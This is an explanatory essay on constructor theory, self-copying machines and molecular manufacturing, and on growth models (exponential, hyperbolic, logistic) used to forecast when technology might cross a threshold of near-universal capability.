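A task is a set of pairs, each matching an input state with an output state. It is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or how well the machine could keep its ability to do so, and impossible otherwise. Marletto notes in *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) that perfection never happens, because real machines make errors and deteriorate. In *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), Deutsch and Marletto propose that every other law of physics can be expressed entirely as a statement about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

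In this theory, a universal constructor is a programmable machine that can perform every task that any possible programmable constructor can. This is much more demanding than von Neumann's version, which had a stockroom. Marletto and colleagues require the machine to find its own power and raw materials and to maintain itself, with the user supplying only a program. They conclude that it must be macroscopic. In 2012, Deutsch had left its minimum size open. He wrote that a molecule-sized universal constructor might become the centrepiece of nanotechnology, but that if the smallest one is much larger, general-purpose nanotechnology will always depend on bigger machines for control and support.

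Deutsch's argument that a universal constructor can exist starts with human engineers. A robot with humanlike hands could presumably build from a program anything that engineers could build from instructions. It could also build any other such robot, so its abilities would include everything people can achieve. If some possible task remained beyond it, that task would presumably require knowledge that some non-human beings could create, and those beings could build their own robot to perform it. A machine that combined the two robots and assigned each task to the right one could do everything either could do, and it seems implausible that a law of nature would forbid the combination.

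The argument has some force, but it assumes that people could write down all their practical skills as instructions, and it does not indicate how long the robot would take. Deutsch calls it a plausibility argument and conjectures that a proof exists. Fourteen years later, Marletto and colleagues expect a proof but still do not offer one.

A task also counts as possible even if it is too expensive to be worth doing. One of Deutsch's examples is turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold. By relativity, this takes at least (M − m)c² of energy. Each extra gram therefore requires at least 9 × 10¹³ joules, or 25 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station generates in a day.

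In a published conversation also called *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch draws the optimistic conclusion that everything is either forbidden by the laws of physics or possible with the right knowledge. The 2012 paper describes the remaining obstacles as "parochial", meaning a lack of knowledge or wealth. It defines wealth as the set of transformations that an entity could perform without creating new knowledge. The capability definition measures almost the same thing, so the parochial obstacles are the ones that matter for the threshold. A civilisation that doesn't know how to grow a kidney hasn't crossed the threshold, even if no law of physics forbids growing one.

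### The jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes what he calls the jump to universality. People improve a system in small steps, usually to solve a local problem, until one more small step lets it do everything in its domain. A Fourmilab review of the book uses writing as an example. A script based on pictures needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell any word that uses its sounds, including words nobody has spoken yet.

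The best precedent is computing. Most early calculating machines did only one kind of job. Once engineers added a few abilities, chiefly following a stored program and choosing the next step based on earlier results, the machines could run any program that fitted in their memory. Deutsch extended this universality to physics, with the principle that a computer could simulate any finite physical system. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) gives an updated version, in which the computer may be a quantum computer and the simulation need not be exact but can be made as accurate as anyone wants.

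If construction has a similar jump, the general reading of the capability definition would have a natural boundary rather than an arbitrary one. Machines would gain new skills one at a time for decades, and then one more, perhaps the ability to make the last of their own components, would make all the rest possible.

There is some reason to expect a jump in chemistry rather than in metalworking. Big Think's *Turing, and Constructor Theory, and The Logic of Universal Survivors* reports Deutsch's view that universal systems have to be digital, combining discrete symbols by rules. This allows error correction. Small errors add up over a long series of continuous adjustments, but a digital system can restore each symbol to its exact value before going on. A machinist's cuts are continuous, while molecules are closer to digital, because two carbon atoms either share a bond or don't, and every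 correctly made molecule of a drug has the same structure.

But construction is also harder than computation. A computer needs no new material except memory to imitate another computer, while a constructor that imitates a steelworks has to find iron ore and withstand the heat. Even in computing, universality is only approximate, because no real computer has unlimited memory. A universal constructor also still needs a program. It could not make a heart valve until someone had worked out how, so it would have the range that the general reading requires but not the autonomy.

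Marletto and colleagues suggest that there may be thresholds between machines that can do only narrow tasks and machines that can keep extending what they build. These thresholds are still a hypothesis, which the researchers suggest future work could test with programmable nanorobots or cells.

### Closure and the last few per cent

Von Neumann's stockroom leaves out most of the practical difficulty, because somebody has to make the motors, chips, bearings and lubricants it holds. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-copying production system can supply itself. RepRap, a 3D printer that a team at the University of Bath designed in the 2000s to copy itself, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owners buy the motors, electronics and metal rods.

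Partial closure can still be useful. A 1980 NASA study of self-copying lunar factories considered shipping the most difficult components, such as electronics, from Earth. If a system makes a fraction c of its own mass and imports the rest, each tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new equipment. That is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure, 100 at 99 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent, so the last few per cent matter much more than the first ninety.

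The last few per cent are also the hardest, partly because designers leave the most difficult parts until the end. Structural beams account for most of a factory's mass and are easy to make. A microchip weighs almost nothing, but producing one requires extremely pure materials, hundreds of process steps and some of the most expensive machines in the world.

Each new process also brings new machinery, which has parts of its own. Suppose the process for making a missing part requires, on average, r further kinds of part that the system can't yet make. Each missing part then requires an average of 1 + r + r² + … new processes, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. That is two processes when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the system never closes. Real factories are more complicated, but the model shows how closure could have a sharp threshold,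 because lowering r from 1 to slightly below 1 makes an endless list of missing parts finite.

Self-copying machines can also lose accuracy over time. If each generation is 1 per cent less accurate than the one before, errors double in about 70 generations. Engineers have ways to prevent this. For example, a machinist who rubs three rough metal plates against each other in turn can make all three flatter than any plate in the workshop. But a self-copying system would need such a method for every property that matters.

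Closure is clearly achievable. Industry as a whole makes all its own machinery, with billions of people helping. A bacterium makes all its own molecular machinery from simple nutrients, and some species do it in about 20 minutes under good conditions. No one yet knows whether a system can be much smaller than the world economy, need no workers, and still make a much wider range of products than a bacterium does.

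### The case for molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build products with machines that place molecules in chosen positions. It is the best-known attempt to combine a bacterium's ability to make all its own parts with industry's range of products. The idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Feynman said that the principles of physics, as far as he could see, "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". He imagined mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size that would make hands at a sixteenth, and so on. Six such steps would shrink the hands about 4,000 times. He foresaw that each generation would need better precision than simple copying would give, and that molecular attraction would make parts stick together at very small scales.

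The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea into a programme. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", programmable molecular machines that would position reactive molecules to control where chemical bonds form. His main evidence that programmable molecular construction breaks no law of physics was that ribosomes already build complicated products molecule by molecule under the control of a code. Assemblers would use harder materials than ribosomes do and make a wider range of products, including more assemblers. The book also described the danger of runaway replicators.

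*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) supplied calculations. One concerned heat, which makes every small object jiggle. If an arm has stiffness k, the typical displacement of its tip is

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a σ of about 0.02 nanometres, far less than the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. If the tip had to stay within 0.1 nanometres of its target along one direction, it would miss about once in a million tries. An arm ten times floppier would miss about once in eight. This explains Drexler's preference for stiff, diamond-like machinery. He also sketched a desktop factory with a mass of about a kilogram that could make roughly its own mass of product in an hour.

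These calculations are fairly strong evidence that thermal motion alone doesn't rule out molecular manufacturing. They are much weaker evidence that the chemistry would work, because even a correctly positioned tip must form the right bond, release its load, and avoid damaging anything nearby.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, disputed the chemistry. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Self-copying assemblers could get around this, since sixty doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ of them. But he thought two problems made such a machine impossible.

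Smalley called one problem "fat fingers". A typical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms moving together in a space about a nanometre across. He thought that controlling the reaction meant controlling every atom with a separate manipulator, and that the manipulators, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit. The other problem, "sticky fingers", was that an atom might bond to the manipulator and fail to come off in the right place.

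Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers either, yet they bring molecules together in the right position and let the normal forces between atoms complete the reaction. The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but replied that enzymes work in water, so a system based on them could make wood or flesh but not steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler responded that his machines would work without a solvent and would position molecules mechanically instead of relying on the random motion that brings them together in a liquid. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together mechanically could control reactions well enough.

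Drexler had the better of the argument over fingers, because ribosomes show that molecular construction is possible. But Smalley was right that they show this only for a small family of materials in water. Drexler had no machine that could do dry, mechanical chemistry, although Smalley cited no law of physics against it. Experiments had made a little progress towards such a machine. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho attached a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom on a very cold surface. They used the tip of a scanning probe microscope, which feels or moves individual atoms with an extremely sharp needle. Experiments had not shown that a tip could do thousands of different reactions, recharge itself and almost never fail.

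People have argued over whether molecular assemblers, quantum computers, controlled fusion and, earlier, aeroplanes were possible. Deutsch thinks these disputes had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science. A valid argument that a task is impossible has to rest on some law of nature.

At Congress's request, the US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that researchers could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve, or the best route to building them. The Council therefore endorsed neither man's conclusion and recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that linked to the theoretical models.

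### What machines can place and design now

Engineers can now put single atoms where they want them, but very slowly. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out its initials with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016, a group in Delft made a memory of about 8,000 bits by moving individual gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms kept at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In 2025, the Sydney company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms, which it had placed in silicon in groups of four and five. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a probe placing one atom a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to assemble them, more than a million times the age of the universe.

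DNA origami has the opposite strengths. Paul Rothemund introduced the method in 2006. It folds a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape, using about 200 short strands to pin it together. Each shape is about 100 nanometres across, and billions of copies can form at once in a test tube because the strands assemble themselves. Researchers have since joined these shapes into structures several hundred nanometres wide.

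However, some strands may be missing from the finished structure. Strauss and colleagues found in 2018 that the share of structures containing a given strand ranged from 48 per cent for strands at the edges to 95 per cent for those in the centre. Even if each of the 200 strands had an independent 95 per cent chance of being in place, only about one structure in 28,000 would be complete (0.95²⁰⁰). Origami can tolerate gaps because neighbouring strands hold the shape, but a machine with 200 essential parts usually can't.

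Protein design has made the most impressive recent progress. Lauko and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used artificial intelligence to design enzymes that split ester bonds. The best had a catalytic efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second. The most efficient natural enzymes reach 10⁸ or more, close to the limit set by how fast molecules meet in water. BindCraft (Pacesa and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, and between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. These results show real control over matter, and cells can make the proteins cheaply, but Smalley had already conceded that materials of this kind could be built.

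In his 2005 chapter, Kurzweil forecast that devices able to make almost any physical product would exist in the 2020s. None existed by October 2026. Probes work with atomic precision but produce almost nothing, DNA origami produces more but with many defects, and protein designers are limited to one family of materials. Commercial 3D printers can use plastics, metals and some living cells, but none can print a working phone from raw materials.

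The decade has three years left, so the forecast could still come true, but that would now require an extraordinary change. The chapter in The Kurzweil Library also describes a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoengineered devices were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he expected that rate to double every decade and so predicted them in 25 calendar years, which would mean around 2030.

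### The physical limits

Physics does set ceilings, and most of them are a long way above present technology. One concerns the energy cost of forgetting. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k_B ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, so the computer has to give off heat of at least

E = k_B T ln 2

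as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which means that one watt could pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. The most efficient supercomputers of 2025 did roughly 70 billion arithmetic operations per joule, so each operation used about five billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An operation involves many bits, which makes the real gap smaller, but it is still huge. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its calculations backwards, could in principle use less energy per step, though it would tend to be slower and need more memory.

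A second limit, on speed, comes from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E can change from one state to a completely distinguishable one at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy. With E = mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is an upper limit for a kilogram of computronium and doesn't describe a real material. If the computer filled one litre, its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion.

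Ordinary solid matter has a much lower limit on computing speed. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If one electronvolt per atom, an energy typical of chemistry, went to computing, the total would be about 8 million joules and the limit about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is one ten-billionth of Lloyd's figure, but still far beyond any existing machine. Estimates of what saturated matter could compute therefore depend heavily on whether the matter must stay solid.

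The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can coordinate. A signal takes at least a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres, 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and more than eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. A computer the size of a planet could do an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but a signal could make the round trip between its opposite sides only about 12 times a second. The parts of a larger machine would have to work more independently, more like the members of a society than the parts of a single mind.

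Waste heat is probably the first limit manufacturers would meet. Suppose that placing each atom in a kilogram of carbon releases 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a few times the energy of a typical bond. Placing all the atoms would then release 50 million joules. A desktop factory that finished the job in an hour would give off 14 kilowatts of heat, about as much as six or seven electric kettles. Finishing in a minute would raise that to more than 800 kilowatts.

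The same problem exists on a planetary scale. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, and radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. Extra heat equal to 1 per cent of that sunlight would raise the Earth's radiating temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.6 degrees, before any climate feedback. This would take about 60 times as much power as civilisation uses now, which is less than six doublings, so a fast-growing industry on Earth could reach this limit long before it approached Landauer's or Lloyd's. It could move its factories into space or use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but the heat would still have to be radiated away.

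None of these limits rules out the general reading of the capability definition. A machine could build almost any useful object while staying billions of times below the limits on computation, and it could deal with heat by working more slowly. But a limit doesn't guarantee that anyone can get close to it. Deutsch discusses machines that could keep working if they already existed, but that nobody could make from natural resources. He counts their tasks as impossible, because a possible task needs an unbroken chain of construction that starts with things found in nature. Nobody has yet found such a chain for a universal constructor that makes all its own parts, or proved that none exists.

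## The argument from exponential improvement to a threshold

People who expect technology to cross the capability threshold within decades mostly argue that it improves exponentially and so must get there. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A single quantity, C, measures technology's ability to manipulate matter and energy.
2. C grows exponentially, so its doubling time is constant.
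3. The threshold, C*, is finite and physically attainable.
4. Growth continues at the same rate until C reaches C*.

If all four are true, technology will cross the threshold, and anyone who knows the doubling time and the gap between C and C* can calculate when.

### The crossing date

Let C₀ be today's value of C and T its doubling time. After t years, C equals C₀ × 2^(t/T), so it reaches C* after

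t* = T × log₂(C*/C₀)

years. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present and the threshold. Any finite gap takes a finite number of doublings, so the argument is valid, and a critic has to reject one of the premises. No known law of physics contradicts premise 3, which leaves the other three.

Suppose that technology has to become a million times better, which takes about 20 doublings. The date then depends heavily on the growth rate:

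| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to close a millionfold gap | Extra time if the gap is a thousand times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 year | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10 per cent | 7.3 years | 145 years | 72 years |
| 3 per cent | 23.4 years | 467 years | 234 years |

The last column explains much of the argument's appeal. A thousandfold underestimate of C* adds only ten doublings, or ten years if each takes a year. Kurzweil (2001) used this to defend his forecasts in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He pointed out that even if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by relatively few years.

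Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives the example of processors that double in performance every 18 months and have to improve a hundredfold to match the brain. They would match it in about ten years, and a tenfold error in the target would shift the date by less than five. However, the estimates of the brain's capacity that Kendiukhov cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. Even with performance doubling every 18 months, the lowest and highest estimates give dates 57 years apart. If performance grew by 3 per cent a year, a tenfold error would shift the date by 78 years.

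Both forecasts at least state the target in the same units as the growth. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Nobody has a comparable figure for command of matter. If C is computations per dollar, C* has to be the number of computations per dollar at which technology can do nearly any physical task. No result in chemistry or engineering gives that number, and it may not exist.

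Kurzweil sometimes uses a different unit, years of progress at today's rate. In his forecast of self-replicating nanodevices, he set C* at the Nobel laureate's estimate of 100 years and converted that into 25 calendar years. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, 25 calendar years bring only about 67 years' worth of progress, and it takes 30 to reach 100. Kurzweil also expects the doubling to speed up, which would close some of the difference. The 100-year estimate is a bigger problem, because it was one panellist's guess.

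### Abilities that have to arrive together

Under the general reading of the capability definition, technology has to meet several requirements at once, including precision, range and autonomy, all at a reasonable cost. Each can have its own gap and its own doubling time. Technology crosses the threshold only when it has met the last of them, so the date is the largest of the separate crossing times:

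t* = max [Tᵢ × log₂(Cᵢ*/Cᵢ₀)]

Suppose, for illustration, that computing must improve a millionfold and improves by 100 per cent a year, control over chemical reactions must improve a thousandfold and improves by 10 per cent a year, and energy supply must grow tenfold and grows by 3 per cent a year. Computing would reach the required level in 20 years, chemistry in 72 and energy in 78. The threshold would therefore be reached in 78 years, when energy supply is sufficient, although energy has by far the smallest gap to close. Doubling the speed of progress in computing would not bring the threshold forward unless better computers also sped up the other two.

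Averaging the three into one index would hide this. Their geometric mean grows by 31 per cent a year and must increase by a factor of about 2,150 to reach its target, which would take 28 years. That is half a century too early.

Components can sometimes substitute for one another. For example, better software might help a chemist find a reaction that needs less heat. If the components were perfect substitutes, C would be a weighted sum of them, and the fastest-growing one would eventually dominate. Real production lies somewhere between perfect substitution and none. Kurzweil's essay attributes the singularity to many intertwined technological revolutions rather than to computation alone. That is plausible, but it means a steep curve for computation is not enough to date the singularity.

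### Why the curve has no special point

Many readers of a graph of exponential growth see the threshold where the curve seems to turn upwards. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls this point the "knee", beyond which growth "turns explosive and profoundly transformative" (quoted on the blog amitp, 2005). The blogger objects that exponential curves have no knees.

Multiplying an exponential by 2ⁿ moves the curve n doubling times to the left, because 2ⁿ × 2^(t/T) = 2^((t + nT)/T). Stretching the vertical axis therefore only slides the curve sideways, and the apparent bend moves with it. On a graph with linear axes, the last 3.3 doublings make up 90 per cent of the height, so the bend always appears just before the right-hand edge. If C doubles every year, a graph that stops in 2026 seems to turn upwards around 2023, and one that stops in 2036 seems to do so around 2033.

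Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objects in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, that if the singularity is the place where the curve looks vertical, people at any date during exponential growth will think it is about to happen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the same effect without treating it as an objection. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, he writes that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve".

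On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a constant, the bend disappears. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes this point about machine intelligence, noting that exponential growth measured in this way "is merely linear". The choice of scale doesn't change the crossing date, because log C reaches log C* when C reaches C*. But it does affect premise 2, because whether a technology improves "exponentially" depends partly on how people score it. The premise has a definite meaning only if C has a natural unit, such as joules, dollars or atoms placed per second.

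Kurzweil accepts most of this. In the 2001 essay he wrote that there is mathematically no rupture and that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that it becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the effects were profound.

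This is a good answer to Kelly, but it makes the special point depend on something other than the curve. Ten million nodes mattered more than ten thousand because of what people could do with a network of that size. Kurzweil's favourite illustration works in the same way. The inventor of chess asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, doubling the number on each square after that. If the emperor's granary holds a trillion grains, he runs out at the 40th square, and if it holds a thousand times as many, he runs out at the 50th. Neither number follows from the doubling alone. Dating the capability threshold likewise requires an estimate of how much ability is enough, based on facts about matter and manufacturing.

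### When the doubling time changes

Technology improves exponentially if its rate of improvement is proportional to the ability it already has. But existing ability could contribute more or less than that. Sandberg's survey uses a more general equation,

dC/dt = kC^φ

in which φ measures how strongly ability feeds its own growth. There are three kinds of solution:

- When φ is 1, C grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k.
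- When φ is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. C eventually grows like a power of time, t^(1/(1 − φ)).
- When φ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2^(φ − 1). Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and C becomes infinite at t = 1/[(φ − 1)kC₀^(φ − 1)].

The last case is a finite-time singularity, and it is the only one of the three that matches the mathematical meaning of the word.

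The table compares five values of φ. In every row C starts out growing at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| φ | Time to close a millionfold gap | Extra time if the gap is a thousand times wider | C becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21,000 years | 643,000 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 313 years | 416 years | Never |
| 1 | 145 years | 72 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 79 years | 13 years | After 105 years |
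| 2 | 10.5 years | Under six minutes | After 10.5 years |

C crosses the threshold in every row, so the conclusion that technology will eventually get there does not depend on exponential growth. The date does depend on it, and is very sensitive to φ. Raising φ from 0.9 to 1.1 brings the threshold forward by more than two centuries, yet the two curves are hard to tell apart at first. After a tenfold increase, which takes about a quarter of a century, C would be growing by 7.9 per cent a year if φ were 0.9 and by 12.7 per cent if it were 1.1. Kendiukhov similarly argues that we cannot identify the right equation for artificial intelligence from today's growth rate, because every candidate fits that rate with some value of k.

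Hutter repeats an argument of this kind by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work and that computers start doing the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings happen within four years. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a strict infinity, and Kendiukhov treats the infinity as a sign that growth must enter a new regime. Neither point matters much for the capability threshold, because the threshold is finite and C would cross it before reaching infinity.

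Walsh describes the opposite case, in which the gains shrink instead of the waiting times. If each improvement is half as large as the last, a system can improve forever without exceeding twice its original level.

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity concerned population. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the human population over about two thousand years. The curve has the form N = K/(T − t), the case where φ is 2, and its denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026. Sandberg describes a model that could produce such a curve, in which more people make more inventions and better technology can support more people.

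The forecast was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but from about 1993 real population growth lagged behind it, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the date passed uneventfully and cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's explanation that the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper came out. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

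The last two reports call the model exponential, which misses what was unusual about it. Exponential growth at a steady 2 per cent a year would have taken the population from three billion, roughly its size in 1960, to only about 11 billion by 2026. The more important lesson, for premise 4, is that the trend broke within a few years of publication even though the curve had fitted two thousand years of data. It broke because people began to have fewer children.

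### The law of accelerating returns as a model

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, growth is faster than exponential but remains finite. The law combines two feedback loops: each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, and a technology that becomes more effective attracts more resources.

His essay turns this into equations for computing. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a dollar buys. He assumes that V = c₁W and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

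To add the second loop, he lets spending on computing grow exponentially, as N = N₀e^(bt), and makes knowledge grow in proportion to total computing power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Writing a for c₁c₂N₀ gives

dW/dt = a e^(bt) W

Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential because W's growth rate, a e^(bt), itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's essay gives a slightly different solution, which simplifies to the form exp(ct²) and has a growth rate that rises linearly rather than exponentially.

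However, the formula he fits to twentieth-century computers is a true double exponential. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). According to this curve, the doubling time was about 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would be a little over four months in 2100.

Under double-exponential growth, C reaches a threshold much sooner. If C initially grows by 10 per cent a year and spending grows by 5 per cent a year, C closes a millionfold gap in 43 years, instead of the 145 it would take at a constant 10 per cent. If C* is a thousand times higher than assumed, C needs only about seven more years to reach it. If this model applied to command of matter, not knowing where the threshold is would therefore hardly matter.

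In the model, spending on computing grows at a fixed rate whatever the computers achieve, and Sandberg objects to this. If knowledge makes the economy richer or its population larger, spending should rise with knowledge. Suppose N is proportional to W^ε, where ε is a small positive number. The equation becomes dW/dt = aW^(1 + ε), and because the exponent is above 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

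This objection is hard to answer because Kurzweil's own statement of the law includes the feedback that his equations leave out. He writes that resources grow with effectiveness, but his equations make them grow with time instead. If the equations included the feedback, growth rates would not stay finite, contrary to his claim.

In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He preferred a logarithmic term, because doubling the number of internet users does not double the internet's value to each user. A small change to this term can make growth become infinite at a finite time. The equation dX/dt = (1 + ln X)X, starting from X = 1, gives the double exponential exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm gives exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2. Kurzweil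 provisionally ruled out the faster growth because he thought infinite information unlikely, so part of the case for his equation is that the alternative has an unacceptable result.

### Ceilings and successors

The models so far all let growth continue forever. In a logistic curve, growth slows as it approaches a ceiling M:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/M)

While C is a tiny fraction of its ceiling M, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is practically exponential. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks all natural growth eventually turns out to be logistic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculates when a logistic curve visibly departs from an exponential. When C has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). The difference is only 11 per cent at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and 15 per cent at 13 per cent, where he thinks most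 people would notice it.

A ceiling isn't always a problem for premise 4. If the threshold C* is below the ceiling M and the starting level is far below both, the logistic curve still reaches the threshold, but later than the exponential by (1/r) ln[1/(1 − C*/M)]. At 10 per cent a year, the delay is 7 years if the ceiling is twice as high as the threshold, and 48 years if the threshold is at 99 per cent of the ceiling. Technology never reaches the threshold if the ceiling is below it, and the early part of a curve contains almost no information about which of the two is higher.

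Modis's own work on population illustrates the difficulty. A logistic curve he fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off during this century, but one he fitted to the last two thousand years levels off at 1,750 billion people around 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way.

He tries to narrow the range with a rule of thumb from biology. Rabbits can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of its final height, and he thinks a growth process at less than a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet have a serious impact on society. By this rule, a technology that is already transforming society can improve by a factor of at most about 14, which rules out a millionfold gap. He supports the rule with US oil production, transistor counts and world population. But personal computers were already changing office work in 1989, when Intel's main processor had 1.2 million transistors.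 Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion, more than 60,000 times as many. The rule is therefore a poor guide to technology, though it may hold for trees and oilfields.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular method follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one method, or "paradigm", nears its limit, another takes over, so overall growth remains exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he predicted that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next. He also argues that technology doesn't run out of resources as rabbits in a new habitat do, because each stage provides better tools and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options.

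The reply shows that premise 4 could be true, but doesn't establish it, because new paradigms must bring enough improvement as well as keep arriving. Suppose the first paradigm yields ten doublings and each later one yields half as many as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold improvement. A threshold 25 doublings away would never be reached, even though a new paradigm always arrives.

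New paradigms also have to arrive in time. A paradigm worth ten doublings lasts ten years if technology improves by 100 per cent a year, and 73 years if it improves by 10 per cent. If growth is faster than exponential, the intervals between paradigms keep shrinking. Sandberg describes a 2007 model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues in which growth of this kind runs into a shortage of resources and collapses, unless an innovation changes the limits in time. Each innovation has to follow after a shorter interval than the one before, until no society could keep up.

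In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil acknowledged that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that the paradigms needed to support it are available and will not saturate. He could name candidates for computing, but the successors for manipulating matter would be methods such as molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet made work.

Modis replies to Kurzweil that the succession of S-curves may itself be logistic. He argues that small S-curves add up to a large one with its own ceiling. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small curves are longest and tallest in the middle of the large one, and a step at 13 or 87 per cent of the overall ceiling lasts only about 30 per cent as long as the longest. He imagines a worker on a computer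 maker's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted.

Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between paradigms as evidence of acceleration, but in Modis's model they appear in the second half of the large curve, as it approaches its ceiling. The intervals alone therefore cannot show which interpretation is right. The size of the steps could help, because in Modis's model each late step also adds less than the one before.

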